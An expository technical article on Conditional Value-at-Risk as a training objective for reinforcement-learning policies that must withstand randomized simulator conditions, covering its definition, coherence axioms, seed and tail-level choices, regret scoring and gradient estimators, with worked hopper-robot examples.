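# Conditional Value-at-Risk as a training objective for policies that must withstand random perturbations

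## What Conditional Value-at-Risk measures across perturbation seeds

Conditional Value-at-Risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst share of cases, such as the worst tenth or hundredth. Mathematicians working on finance developed it around 2000 to measure how much a portfolio loses in bad markets. Engineers and machine-learning researchers have since adopted it as an objective for training policies. A policy is a learned rule that maps what a robot, vehicle or program observes to its next action. Training usually aims for a good average result, but a policy with a good average can still fail badly on a small share of the disturbances, physical parameters or starting conditions it meets. An objective that includes CVaR gives those failures more weight.

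### One robot, two kinds of seed

*EPOpt* (2016), for example, studied a simulated two-dimensional "hopper", a one-legged robot that has to move forward without falling, and varied the mass of its torso. Policies trained on a single mass fell over when the mass was even slightly different. A policy trained on masses drawn from a bell-shaped distribution succeeded at almost every mass tested, with almost no loss in performance.

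Suppose the simulator draws a new torso mass and a new ground friction each time the hopper starts. One attempt, from the start to a fall or the time limit, is a run (many papers write "episode" or "rollout"). Each run has a loss L, and a higher loss is worse. For the hopper, L is the number of metres left on a 20-metre course when the run ends. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, normally scores a run by its total reward, called the return. L is then minus the return.

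A perturbation seed is a number that fixes every random condition of one run, including mass and friction. The conditions are drawn from a probability distribution called the perturbation distribution. Two policies run on the same seed face the same conditions, so their losses are comparable.

A training seed, unlike a perturbation seed, fixes the randomness of the learning process, such as the initial weights of the neural network. Changing the training seed produces a new policy, while changing the perturbation seed produces a new run of the same policy. CVaR can be computed on the spread of scores from either. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) defines a separate metric for each. "Risk across runs" applies CVaR to the final performance of many training runs, to measure how bad an unlucky training run is. "Risk across fixed-policy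 rollouts" applies CVaR to repeated runs of a trained policy. Chan, Fishman and colleagues suggest holding one source of randomness constant when the two need to be separated.

Pooling losses across training seeds and perturbation seeds can make CVaR misleading. Suppose a team trains ten hoppers from ten training seeds and tests each on 100 perturbation seeds, and one hopper never learns to leave the start line. If the team pools all 1,000 losses, the worst tenth consists entirely of that hopper's runs, so CVaR doesn't measure how the other nine cope with a heavy torso. Training on CVaR across perturbation seeds targets each policy's worst losses, but it doesn't protect against a training run that fails outright. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) measures the spread across training runs with an interquartile range (the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles)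 and uses CVaR only for the rollouts of each trained policy.

### From the edge of the tail to its average

Value-at-Risk (VaR) and CVaR both describe the worst share α of losses across many runs. This α is the tail level, and 0.1 means the worst 10%. VaR is the minimum loss in that share, and CVaR is the average loss. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, drew the same distinction for portfolios and found it odd that financial risk managers mostly asked about the minimum loss rather than the expected loss.

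The exact definition uses the quantile function. For a number u between 0 and 1, let q(u) be the smallest loss x such that at least a share u of runs lose x or less. Then VaR at level α is q(1−α), and

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} q(u)\,du .$$

The integral adds up the quantiles across the tail, and the factor 1/α turns the sum into an average. Each quantile is a VaR at its own level, so CVaR is the average of VaR over all levels from 0 to α. This is why it is also called average value-at-risk. The most common alternative name is expected shortfall. Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, also list mean excess loss, mean shortfall and tail VaR.

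Sign and level conventions differ between papers. From here on, L is a loss, the tail is the upper one, and α is the share of runs in the tail. When the quantity is a return, the relevant tail is the lower one. For example, Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, maximize the average of the lowest fraction α of returns, which is the same problem with the sign reversed. Other authors specify the share of runs outside the tail, so they write 0.9 where α here is 0.1.

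### Two policies on ten seeds

In a hypothetical example, two hopper policies run a course under the same ten perturbation seeds. Policy A strides fast and stops 1 metre short of the end on nine seeds, but on the tenth it falls early and stops 11 metres short. Policy B shuffles and stops 3 metres short on all ten.

The mean loss is 2 for A and 3 for B, so A is better by the mean. At α = 0.2, the tail holds the two worst runs. For A, their losses are 11 and 1, which gives a VaR of 1 and a CVaR of (11 + 1)/2 = 6. For B, both losses are 3, so VaR and CVaR are both 3. A is therefore also better by VaR, but B is better by CVaR. The loss of 11 from the fall doesn't affect VaR, which here is the smaller of the two tail losses.

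| Tail level α | CVaR of A | CVaR of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 6 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 3 |
| 0.05 | 11 | 3 |

At α = 1 the tail contains every run, and CVaR is the mean loss. As α shrinks towards 0, only the worst run remains, and CVaR becomes the maximum loss. For any α from 0.1 to 1, A's CVaR equals 1 + 1/α, so the two policies tie at α = 0.5. A is the better choice when averaging over more than the worst half of runs, and B is better when averaging over less. The definition of CVaR doesn't set α, so the ranking depends on the value chosen.

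Policy A also shows why the definition needs an integral. Many texts define CVaR as the expected loss given that the loss is at least VaR. For A at α = 0.2, VaR is 1 and all ten runs lose at least 1, so this definition gives the plain mean, 2, which is too low. Counting only losses strictly above VaR gives 11, which is too high. Both methods fail because nine runs tie at VaR and only one of them belongs in the tail. The integral includes only the share of the tied runs that belongs there, even if that share includes a fraction of a run. At α = 0.25, the tail holds two and a half runs, and the integral counts the last one at half weight: (11 + 1 + 0.5)/2.5 = 5. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2002) showed that the conditional definition agrees with the integral when losses are continuous and can fall below it when they are not. Ties are common in practice, for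 instance when a loss counts collisions or failed tests.

The same paper proved two facts that matter when estimating these numbers from samples. First, CVaR changes continuously with α, whereas VaR can jump. Policy A's VaR, for instance, jumps from 1 to 11 as α drops below 0.1. Second, the average of the worst α of a sample converges to the true CVaR as the sample grows, even when the sample VaR does not converge. If a simulator kept drawing runs with A's nine-to-one odds, the sample VaR at exactly α = 0.1 would keep switching between 1 and 11, while the average of the worst tenth would approach 11.

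Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, use this estimator on simulated robots that must reach goals while avoiding hazards. They run each trained policy for 100 episodes, each with a new layout, and average the costs of the ten worst. In their example, a policy incurs no cost in 90 episodes and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well below a budget of 25, but its CVaR at α = 0.1 is 100. Constrained policy optimisation, a standard method, produced a similar gap on one navigation task, with a mean cost of 19 and a CVaR of 139. Both figures are averages over three training runs, with CVaR computed within each run before averaging to keep training seeds separate from perturbation seeds.

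### The axioms and what they rule out

In finance, VaR was the standard measure before CVaR existed, and the case against it began with a list of axioms. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that any measure of risk should have and gave the name "coherent" to measures that have them all. In terms of losses they are:

- Monotonicity: if one policy loses at least as much as another on every seed, its risk is at least as high.
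- Translation invariance: adding a fixed amount to the loss of every run adds the same amount to the risk.
- Positive homogeneity: multiplying every loss by a positive number multiplies the risk by that number.
- Subadditivity: the risk of a sum of two losses is no greater than the sum of their separate risks.

VaR satisfies the first three and breaks the fourth, as a three-outcome example adapted from Acerbi and Tasche's 2002 paper shows. Suppose a heavy torso makes the hopper fall on 6% of seeds, slippery ground makes it fall on a different 6%, and every fall costs 100 in repairs. Set α = 0.1. Each cause produces falls on fewer than 10% of seeds, so the VaR of each loss is 0. The two causes together produce falls on 12% of seeds, so the VaR of the total loss is 100. An engineer who checked the VaR of each cause separately would miss this risk. CVaR gives 60 for each cause (100 × 0.06/0.1)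 and 100 for the total, which is below the sum of 120.

Acerbi and Tasche gave a short proof in 2001 that CVaR never breaks the rule. Over the ten runs out of 100 with the worst *total* loss, the loss from the torso adds up to no more than it does over the ten runs where torso loss is worst. The same holds for the loss from slipping. Adding the two bounds gives the inequality.

In 2000, Rockafellar and Uryasev made CVaR practical with a method for minimising it that also finds VaR. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) extended the theory to losses with ties, which finite sets of sampled scenarios produce. Acerbi and Tasche proved in 2002 that expected shortfall and CVaR, which had been defined separately, are the same quantity. In 2014 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision replaced VaR with CVaR in its guidelines for market risk.

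### Which axioms a controller needs

In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) consider one by one whether the axioms written for banks should also apply to robots. They assume that all costs are in money, and imagine a certification agency that demands a deposit large enough to cover a robot's possible damage. They argue that monotonicity, translation invariance and positive homogeneity should hold for any robot.

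Monotonicity is the property with the strongest justification, because a measure that violates it can make training prefer a policy that is worse under every disturbance. Majumdar and Pavone illustrate the problem with a popular alternative to CVaR, the mean plus the variance. One controller has losses of 1, 2, 3 and 4 under four equally likely disturbances, and another has losses of 2, 2, 3 and 4. The first is better under one disturbance and equal under the rest, but it scores 3.75 against the second's 3.4375 because its losses are more spread out. Minimizing the measure therefore selects the worse controller.

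Translation invariance and positive homogeneity matter less outside finance. In finance, they guarantee that a deposit covers a known extra charge and scales with the currency, but a hopper's loss in metres needs no deposit. The properties are still modestly useful, because adding a constant to the reward or changing its units does not change the ranking of policies, and a limit on CVaR keeps its meaning if one converts the limit too.

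Subadditivity is the contested axiom. The standard case for it is a bank with many branches, whose regulator wants to know that if each branch holds enough capital for its own risk, the total is enough for the whole bank. Majumdar and Pavone accept it for high-level decisions, where a robot or a fleet can spread its risks, but doubt that it means much for low-level control. Their example is a humanoid whose cost is the sum of its torso tilt and its gaze error. The robot cannot perform the two tasks separately, so there are no separate risks to compare with the combined one. Majumdar and Pavone leave open whether to drop the axiom for such tasks. The other standard argument for subadditivity, also from finance, is that together with positive homogeneity it makes a portfolio's risk a convex function, so any local minimum is global. That benefit mostly disappears when the policy is a neural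 network, because its loss is already non-convex in the weights. The hopper with two causes of falling still gives a reason to want subadditivity in a controller, since engineers check failure modes one at a time and then add up the risks.

For a controller, the better reason to avoid VaR is that it doesn't measure how bad the tail is. In another of Majumdar and Pavone's examples, one controller has a cost of 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. A second has a cost of 1, 1.99 or ten billion with the same probabilities. At α = 0.3 their VaRs are 2 and 1.99, so minimizing VaR selects the second controller. The CVaR is about 2.7 for the first controller and 6.7 billion for the second.

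Majumdar and Pavone add two further axioms, both of which CVaR satisfies. Comonotone additivity requires that the risks of two losses add up exactly when the losses always rise and fall together. Law invariance requires that risk depend only on the distribution of losses. A hopper that falls with heavy torsos therefore has the same CVaR as one that falls on slippery ground if they fall equally often and equally badly. Identifying which conditions produce the losses in the tail requires inspecting the individual seeds.

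## Choosing what varies, what is scored and how much of the tail to penalise

CVaR depends only on the distribution of losses, so anything that affects that distribution also affects the trained policy. Before training starts, a designer has to decide which conditions the seeds vary, how to score a run, and what share of runs counts as the tail.

### What a seed controls

Robotics researchers call the practice of varying a simulator's conditions domain randomisation. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, 2021) lists the usual candidates: the mass and shape of bodies, friction, motor delays, sensor noise and, if the robot has a camera, colours and lighting. It recommends starting with the few parameters that prior knowledge marks as important, because the number of combinations to cover grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Work on walking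 robots mostly focuses on terrain and contact, while drones benefit from simulated gusts of wind.

The conditions need not be physical. *World Models as Adversaries* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2026) trains a planner for self-driving cars while varying the behaviour of other vehicles. A learned traffic model selects one or two of these vehicles and steers them to make the planner fail. *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (Wen, Tao and colleagues, 2026) treats each prompt for a language model as a separate task, just as it treats each setting of a robot's physics.

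Most researchers draw physical parameters once, at the start of each run, and then hold them constant. Muratore and colleagues explain why using the example of a stack of cubes. If the cubes change size during a run, they overlap or lose contact unless the simulator also moves them. Moving them means the policy observes motion that no force produced. Random pushes can change at every step without this problem. Parameters should also stay physically possible, since a negative mass can make the simulation numerically unstable. Representing the mass by its logarithm keeps it positive.

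Conditions that no policy can survive are a bigger problem for CVaR than for the mean. Suppose the hopper's motor is dead on one seed in ten, so every policy stays at the start line on those seeds. At α = 0.1 those seeds make up the whole tail, so good and bad policies get the same CVaR. Their means can still differ because the mean includes the other nine seeds. Muratore and colleagues warn of a similar problem in adversarial training, where an unrestricted adversary can always create a scenario that the policy cannot win.

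### Redrawing the seeds or keeping a fixed set

Training can draw new seeds at every update or reuse one set throughout. *PEGASUS* (Ng and Jordan, 2000) proposed reusing one set for policy search, which makes the simulator deterministic. Comparing policies on shared seeds uses common random numbers, a statistical technique from the 1950s. It reduces the variance of the comparison when the two policies' losses tend to rise and fall together across seeds.

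A policy trained on a fixed set of conditions can overfit to them. Muratore and colleagues describe a measure of this called the simulation optimisation bias, the amount by which a policy's performance on its training conditions overstates its performance on new draws from the same distribution. The bias is always optimistic, and in expectation it shrinks as the number of training conditions grows. CVaR makes a fixed set effectively smaller. With 200 seeds and α = 0.05, only the worst ten determine the objective at any moment, and a flexible policy can learn their quirks. Other seeds enter the tail as the policy improves on those ten, which limits the overfitting but doesn't remove it.

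Redrawing prevents the policy from memorising particular seeds, but it makes each update noisier, because an unlucky draw can make a policy look worse. It also means the designer can't keep a list of hard seeds. Wen and colleagues show that one update can reverse which of two tasks is harder, so difficulty estimates from the previous policy go out of date, with an error that can grow in proportion to the learning rate. Their method therefore draws a new pool of candidate tasks at each update and predicts each task's loss under the next policy, without running them all. A simpler compromise is to redraw the training seeds at every update, use the same seeds for any policies under direct comparison, and track progress on a separate fixed set.

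### Variation between perturbations and chance within one

If a perturbation seed fixes every random condition and the policy acts deterministically, each seed produces exactly one loss. But many designers fix only the lasting conditions, such as mass and friction, and let gusts, sensor noise or the policy's own choices vary randomly. Each perturbation, here meaning one setting of the lasting conditions, then has a distribution of losses.

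*Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) gives the example of an automated taxi. The day's traffic is unknown in the morning but affects every trip, while delays at traffic lights and pedestrian crossings vary from trip to trip. The route through the city centre is fastest on average but occasionally very slow, when both the traffic and these delays are bad. Uncertainty about lasting conditions, such as the day's traffic, is "epistemic", and the randomness that remains once they are known is "aleatoric".

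CVaR can account for both the choice of perturbation and the variation in loss under a given perturbation, or for the choice of perturbation alone. Suppose perturbations X and Y are equally likely, X always produces a loss of 4, and Y produces a loss of 0 or 10 with equal chance. A quarter of all runs then lose 10, so at α = 0.25 the CVaR over single runs is 10. Averaging within each perturbation first gives 4 for X and 5 for Y. The worst quarter now lies entirely within Y, so CVaR is 5.

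The two versions can also rank policies differently. If a new policy still loses 4 under X but always loses 6 under Y, the CVaR of single runs falls from 10 to 6, while the CVaR of the averages rises from 5 to 6.

Scoring single runs makes sense when one bad run does the harm, as when a fall breaks the robot. Scoring the average over runs makes sense when the consequences build up over many runs under the same conditions. Zhu, Liu and Zhou (2015), in *Risk Quantification in Stochastic Simulation under Input Uncertainty*, describe a call centre that pays a penalty if it answers too few calls in time. One slow call hardly matters, but a misjudged arrival rate affects every call, and the company cannot easily add operators later. Wen and colleagues also score each task by its expected loss before taking CVaR across tasks. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls this version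 "Bayesian epistemic CVaR".

Estimating the averages requires repeated runs of each perturbation. Zhu and colleagues analyse the obvious method, which is to draw N perturbations, run each M times, and compute the CVaR of the N sample averages. If M is small, random variation between runs spreads out the sample averages and makes the tail look worse than it is. In the example with X and Y, the true value is 5, but as N grows the estimate approaches 10 with one run per perturbation, 7.5 with two, about 6.9 with four and about 6.0 with sixteen.

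The bias shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/M, under smoothness conditions that this two-perturbation example doesn't meet. The sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so an efficient design increases N in proportion to M². In one of Zhu and colleagues' test problems, with α = 0.05, the best use of roughly 10,000 simulations was 824 perturbations with 13 runs each, and the best use of roughly 10 million was 82,429 perturbations with 122 runs each. They also suggest giving extra runs to perturbations near the edge of the tail, where noise is most likely to move a perturbation into or out of the tail.

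*Improved Convergence Rate of Nested Simulation with LSE on Sieve* (2023) states the same rule for a total budget Γ as about Γ^(2/3) perturbations with Γ^(1/3) runs each. It adds that if the average loss changes smoothly enough with the conditions, fitting a curve across perturbations can replace most of the repeated runs, so a roughly constant number of runs per perturbation is enough.

### Total loss, safety cost or regret

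The total loss of a run is the simplest score, but it can hide failures. Schubert, Rosenhahn and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated two-legged walker that earns up to 300 points for distance and loses 100 for a fall. A policy that falls early on a few courses can have the same average return as one that falls near the end of most courses. The methods they compared had fairly similar average returns, but failure rates differed by a factor of up to seven. CVaR of the return only partly solves this, because a run that ends in a late fall can still outscore a slow run with no fall. A designer can instead count falls as a separate safety cost, as Tetteh and Fleming did with hazards, and apply CVaR to that cost.

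A third option is to score regret, the policy's loss minus a reference policy's loss on the same seed. Nie and colleagues do this for their driving planner, with a frozen earlier planner as the reference. They argue that a planner's absolute score under attack can mostly reflect how difficult the scene is. Training on the tail of absolute scores would then concentrate on scenes that are hard for any planner, where the losses may be unavoidable. The tail of regret contains the planner's own failures, since the reference did better under the same attack.

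Suppose the reference loses 10 at a blocked junction and 1 on an open road, while the new planner loses 9 and 4. At α = 0.5, the tail of absolute losses is the junction, but the tail of regret is the open road, where the new planner loses 3 more than the reference. The reference's loss on a given seed is constant, so subtracting it doesn't change which adjustments help on that seed, only which seeds enter the tail. At α = 1, where every seed counts equally, regret and absolute loss lead to the same policy.

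Nie and colleagues apply this idea only within each scene. They compute CVaR over two attacks, one by a single vehicle and one by a pair, and then average over scenes, so the tail never selects one scene over another. Removing CVaR lowered the planner's score on hard scenes, which supports using it. However, the main ablation of the training objective has no variant that keeps CVaR and replaces regret with absolute loss, so the preference for regret rests mainly on the argument for it.

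That argument is weaker when the reference planner does poorly on hard scenes. At the junction, both planners lose about 10, but a better one might slow down earlier and lose 3. Regret there is −1, so the scene with the most avoidable harm gets no weight. Hard scenes may also be where most crashes happen, and regret discounts a crash if the reference would have crashed too, even though the harm is the same. Low regret in the tail shows only that the planner rarely does much worse than its reference, not that it is safe.

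Using the best possible policy for each scene as the reference closes part of this gap, because regret then measures avoidable loss. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) introduced a method for choosing training environments based on minimax regret, the rule of making the worst-case regret as small as possible. But *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) found that some regret is irreducible when the best action depends on facts the agent can't observe. Training stagnates on the environments with the highest irreducible regret, and the policy may perform poorly on a large share of the others. This is the same problem as the dead motor, with irreducible regret in place of unavoidable loss. A single reference policy with the same sensors as the new policy avoids it, because the new policy can always reach zero regret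 by copying the reference.

Training can use both regret and an absolute measure of safety. Nie and colleagues combine the tail of regret with separate limits on safety violations, partly so that the planner can't evade an attacker by driving off the road. However, those limits apply to the average violation rate, so they don't control its tail. When hard scenes can cause injury, a CVaR of absolute safety cost is a more direct safeguard than regret, which is better suited to deciding where extra training is likely to help.

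### What α protects against

The tail level α can look like an arbitrary choice, but an equivalent definition of CVaR gives it a concrete meaning. In this dual form, CVaR is the worst average loss over all reweightings of the outcomes that multiply no outcome's probability by more than 1/α:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L)=\max_{w}\ \mathbb{E}[wL]\quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le w\le \frac{1}{\alpha},\quad \mathbb{E}[w]=1 .$$

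Here w is the factor that multiplies an outcome's probability, and the condition E[w] = 1 keeps the total probability at 1. Policy A from the earlier example stopped 1 metre short on nine seeds and fell 11 metres short on the tenth. Each seed has a probability of 0.1, which a reweighting at α = 0.2 can multiply by at most 5, so no seed's probability can exceed 0.5. The worst reweighting gives the tenth seed a probability of 0.5 and spreads the other 0.5 over the remaining seeds, so the expected shortfall is 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × 1 = 6 metres. This equals the average of the two worst runs.

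The dual form of CVaR implies that if deployment makes no outcome more than 1/α times as likely as it was in training, the average loss in deployment cannot exceed the training CVaR. Suppose the hopper's torso mass is drawn evenly between 3 and 9 kg in training, but is spread evenly between 8 and 9 kg in deployment. Those masses are six times as likely as in training, so any α up to 1/6 covers the change. When several independent conditions shift at once, their factors multiply. If friction also moves into the worst sixth of its range, the combined factor is 36, so α must be at most 1/36, or about 0.028.

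The limit of 1/α applies to the probability of a whole run. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2025) describes this as an adversary with a budget for the entire trajectory rather than for each time step. A small change at every step can therefore use up the budget. If a sensor's error rate doubles from 1% to 2% per step, a run of 1,000 steps with 20 errors becomes about 50 times as likely.

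Rigter and colleagues prove that the budget also covers both kinds of randomness, and that the factors for each multiply. In the example with X and Y, α = 0.25 allows a factor of 4. Doubling the probability of Y uses a factor of 2, and doubling the chance of the bad outcome within Y uses another 2. Together they make a loss of 10 certain, so the CVaR of single runs is 10. For the CVaR of averages, the adversary can change only how likely X and Y are. The worst it can do is make Y certain, which gives a CVaR of 5. Because the adversary has fewer options in this case, the CVaR of averages can never exceed the CVaR of single runs.

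No value of α covers a perturbation that the generator cannot produce, because its probability is zero and multiplying by 1/α leaves it at zero. A torso of 9.5 kg lies outside the guarantee even at α = 0.001. Widening the generator would fix this. Foffano and colleagues do something like this with a diffusion model, a network that learns to produce whole trajectories from noise. They steer it towards trajectories with low returns, including some from regions that the agent hasn't explored. Whether those trajectories could happen on a real robot depends on the learned model, so the method widens the range of trajectories the policy trains on but doesn't extend the guarantee to the real world.

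### Fixed and adaptive tail levels

Designers could read α off the dual form if they knew how far deployment would differ from training, but they usually don't. Experiments show that the best α varies between settings. In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Zeng and Dixit (2025) trained policies for a four-legged robot at five values of α from 0.05 to 0.75. For comparison, they also trained with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm that maximises average return. They trained on flat ground with varied joint settings and sensor noise, then tested every policy in eight unfamiliar simulated settings.

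No single α was best under every disturbance. Small values did best with drifting sensor noise, delayed commands, rough ground and random pushes. With the noise and the delays, α = 0.05 had nearly twice PPO's average return. A moderate α of 0.25 was best with changed friction and with outdated observations, and PPO was best on a slope and with a wider range of motor gains. Rough ground never occurred in training, so the dual form doesn't explain the gain there. Caution learned under one kind of disturbance sometimes helps with another, but the result on the slope shows that it doesn't always.

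Zeng and Dixit also ran three of the policies on a real Unitree Go2 robot, with 15 trials per policy in each setting. On flat ground, all three succeeded in every trial, and PPO earned the most reward per second.

| Policy | Success on ramp | Success on grass | Reward per second on grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.05 | 55% | 85% | 1.01 |
| α = 0.25 | 70% | 60% | 1.14 |
| PPO | 30% | 55% | 1.09 |

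The most cautious policy took short steps and sometimes failed to climb the ramp, but the same caution kept it upright on grass with hidden obstacles.

To avoid choosing α in advance, Zeng and Dixit let the robot choose among the three policies with a bandit algorithm. After each short episode, the algorithm selects the policy whose average reward could plausibly be the highest, given the results so far. On flat ground and the ramp, it settled on the policy with the highest reward within about two minutes. On grass, it ruled out α = 0.05, the policy that stayed upright most often, and kept switching between the other two. The algorithm maximises average reward, so it can discard the safest policy, as Zeng and Dixit acknowledge. It also has to try the worse policies before it can reject them, which is a problem if one fall can break the robot.

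Automatic Risk Adaptation (ARA), the method of Schubert and colleagues, changes α at every step. It belongs to a family of methods that predict a distribution of future returns for each action and choose the action with the best CVaR, so its α applies to predictions at one step, not to whole runs across seeds. ARA trains a small network on the states seen so far and uses the network's error u on the current state to measure how unfamiliar that state is. It then sets α = e^(−u), so α is near 1 in familiar states and smaller in unfamiliar ones.

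Schubert and colleagues motivated ARA with a grid world in which wind can push the agent into lava. The best fixed α was 0.4 under the training wind, 0.5 when that wind strengthened, and 0.1 or 0.9 when it changed direction. These exact values mean little, because each result comes from only 100 episodes and which of the roughly ten α levels comes out best is partly luck. The effect of a poor choice is clearer. With an east wind, failure rates across these levels ranged from 34% to 49%.

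On simulated robots whose friction and mass varied by up to 20%, the ranking of fixed levels reversed between tasks. An α of 0.25 was best for a four-legged "ant", and 0.75 was best for a hopper. ARA's final return was at least 14% higher than any alternative's on the ant and about equal to the best on the hopper. On the two-legged walker, its failure rate was a quarter of the risk-neutral agent's and a seventh of the fixed-level agents'. ARA did less well on an ant with constant friction and mass, where the agent in some training runs remained too cautious to explore and never learned to walk properly.

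A later comparison found less benefit from adapting α. In *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested a simulated boat among obstacles and hidden currents. On the hardest courses, a conventionally trained agent succeeded 73% of the time with α = 1, 67% with 0.75, 43% with 0.5 and 17% with 0.25. Setting α by the distance to the nearest obstacle gave 74%, no real improvement on ignoring risk (α = 1), and setting it by the spread of the predicted bad returns gave 65%. On an indoor drone task, both adaptive rules succeeded less often than the best fixed level, 0.5.

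The boat probably failed at low α partly because it trained with α = 1 and used lower levels only at deployment, whereas the drone trained with a new α drawn for each episode. Sensors are a further limit, since distance to an obstacle does not indicate whether there is a hidden current. An adaptive rule therefore needs a signal that tracks the danger, and it should outperform both the best fixed level and α = 1 before a designer accepts the added complexity.

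## Computing the gradient from a batch of seeds

Training lowers the objective by changing the policy's weights θ in small steps, so it needs the gradient of CVaR with respect to θ. This gradient looks hard to compute because CVaR averages the losses beyond VaR, and VaR also depends on the policy. Each step therefore changes both the losses and the set of runs in the tail.

### Finding VaR and CVaR together

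Rockafellar and Uryasev solved this problem by writing CVaR as the minimum of a simpler function:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L)=\min_{t}\;\Big\{\,t+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(L-t,\,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

Here t is a trial threshold, and max(L − t, 0) is the amount by which a run's loss exceeds it, or zero if it doesn't. Policy A from the earlier example stops 1 metre short on nine seeds and 11 metres short on the tenth. With α = 0.2 and t = 1, only the tenth run's loss exceeds the threshold, by 10 metres. The expected excess is 0.1 × 10 = 1, and the function equals 1 + 1/0.2 = 6, which is A's CVaR. With t = 5, the tenth run's excess is 6 metres, and the function equals 5 + 0.6/0.2 = 8. With t = 0, every run's loss exceeds the threshold, and the function equals 10.

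The minimum is at VaR. Raising t by a small amount adds that amount to the first term and subtracts P(L > t)/α times as much from the second, so the slope is 1 − P(L > t)/α. The slope is negative while more than a share α of runs have losses above t, and positive once fewer do. When exactly a share α of runs have losses above t, t is VaR, and the function equals VaR plus the tail's average excess over VaR, which is CVaR. The slope can also be zero over a whole interval. For policy A at α = 0.1, the function equals 11 for every t from 1 to 11, and VaR is the left end of that interval.

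Minimising the formula over the policy and t together gives the same policy as minimising CVaR directly, so training can treat t as one more weight. Rockafellar and Uryasev also proved that the joint problem is convex if the loss is convex in the decision. For their portfolios, using a finite set of sampled scenarios turned it into a linear program. A neural network policy's loss isn't convex in its weights, but the function is still convex in t, so finding the right threshold for a given policy remains easy.

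*Learning Robust Options by Conditional Value at Risk Optimization* (Hiraoka, Imagawa and colleagues, 2019) uses the formula this way for simulated robots with random physical parameters. After each batch of runs, the method takes one gradient step on the policy and another on t. At α = 0.1, if 15% of runs exceed t, the slope is 1 − 0.15/0.1 = −0.5 and the step raises t. If only 5% exceed it, the slope is 0.5 and the step lowers t. The threshold follows VaR with some delay as the policy changes. The alternative is to sort each batch by loss and read the threshold off the sorted list.

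### Gradients through a differentiable simulator

Suppose the simulator can report how the loss on each seed would change with θ. The gradient of CVaR is then the average of the loss gradients over the tail runs:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta L\;\mathbf{1}\{L>v\}\big],$$

where v is VaR and the indicator **1** is 1 for runs in the tail and 0 for the rest. If a batch of ten seeds has two tail runs with loss gradients of 3 and 1, the estimate at α = 0.2 is 2, whatever the gradients of the other eight.

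Hong and Liu derived this form in 2009, and He (2019), in *Sensitivity estimation of conditional value at risk using randomized quasi-Monte Carlo*, gives a short proof. Setting t = v in Rockafellar and Uryasev's function and differentiating gives

$$\nabla v+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\nabla L-\nabla v)\,\mathbf{1}\{L>v\}\big]
=\nabla v\Big(1-\frac{P(L>v)}{\alpha}\Big)+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla L\,\mathbf{1}\{L>v\}\big].$$

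The bracket is zero because P(L > v) = α, so the derivative of the threshold drops out. Equivalently, v minimizes the function over t, so a small move away from v barely changes the function's value. The gradient calculation can therefore ignore how VaR shifts as the policy changes.

The proof requires that the loss on each seed change continuously with θ and that the probability of a loss exactly equal to VaR be zero. A loss that counts falls violates both conditions. A tiny change in θ leaves the number of falls unchanged on almost every seed, so the loss gradients are zero even when a different policy would fall less often. When the conditions hold, this "pathwise" estimate usually has lower variance than the likelihood-ratio estimate described below, as He notes.

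A learned model can replace the differentiable simulator. In *Improving Robustness via Risk Averse Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Zhang and Chen (2020) train a network to generate 51 samples of the future return from a given state and action. They average the worst samples, differentiate that average with respect to the action, and backpropagate the result to the policy's weights. Their CVaR measures risk in the future return from a single state, not variation across perturbation seeds. In tests with random noise on the motor commands, the most robust policy used a mild tail level of 0.9 on a simulated two-legged "half-cheetah" and 0.5 on a walker.

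### Gradients from the policy's own probabilities

Many simulators and real robots return a loss without a gradient. *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* (Tamar, Glassner and Mannor, 2014) derives a form of the gradient that needs only the policy's action probabilities. The policy must act partly at random, for example by drawing each motor torque from a bell curve centred on the network's output, so that changing θ changes how likely each run is.

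For each run, let S be the sum over all steps of ∇ log π(a|s), where π(a|s) is the probability of the action a that the policy took in state s. Moving θ in the direction of S makes that run's actions more likely. A run's probability also depends on the physics and the seed, but neither depends on θ, so they disappear from the gradient and nobody has to model them. The result is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(L-v)\,S\;\mathbf{1}\{L>v\}\big].$$

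The likelihood-ratio form of the gradient, which in reinforcement learning is a CVaR policy gradient, weights each tail run in proportion to how far its loss exceeds VaR and gives runs outside the tail no weight. A step that lowers CVaR makes the actions in the tail runs less likely. Luo and Delage describe this method as still common and practical in 2026.

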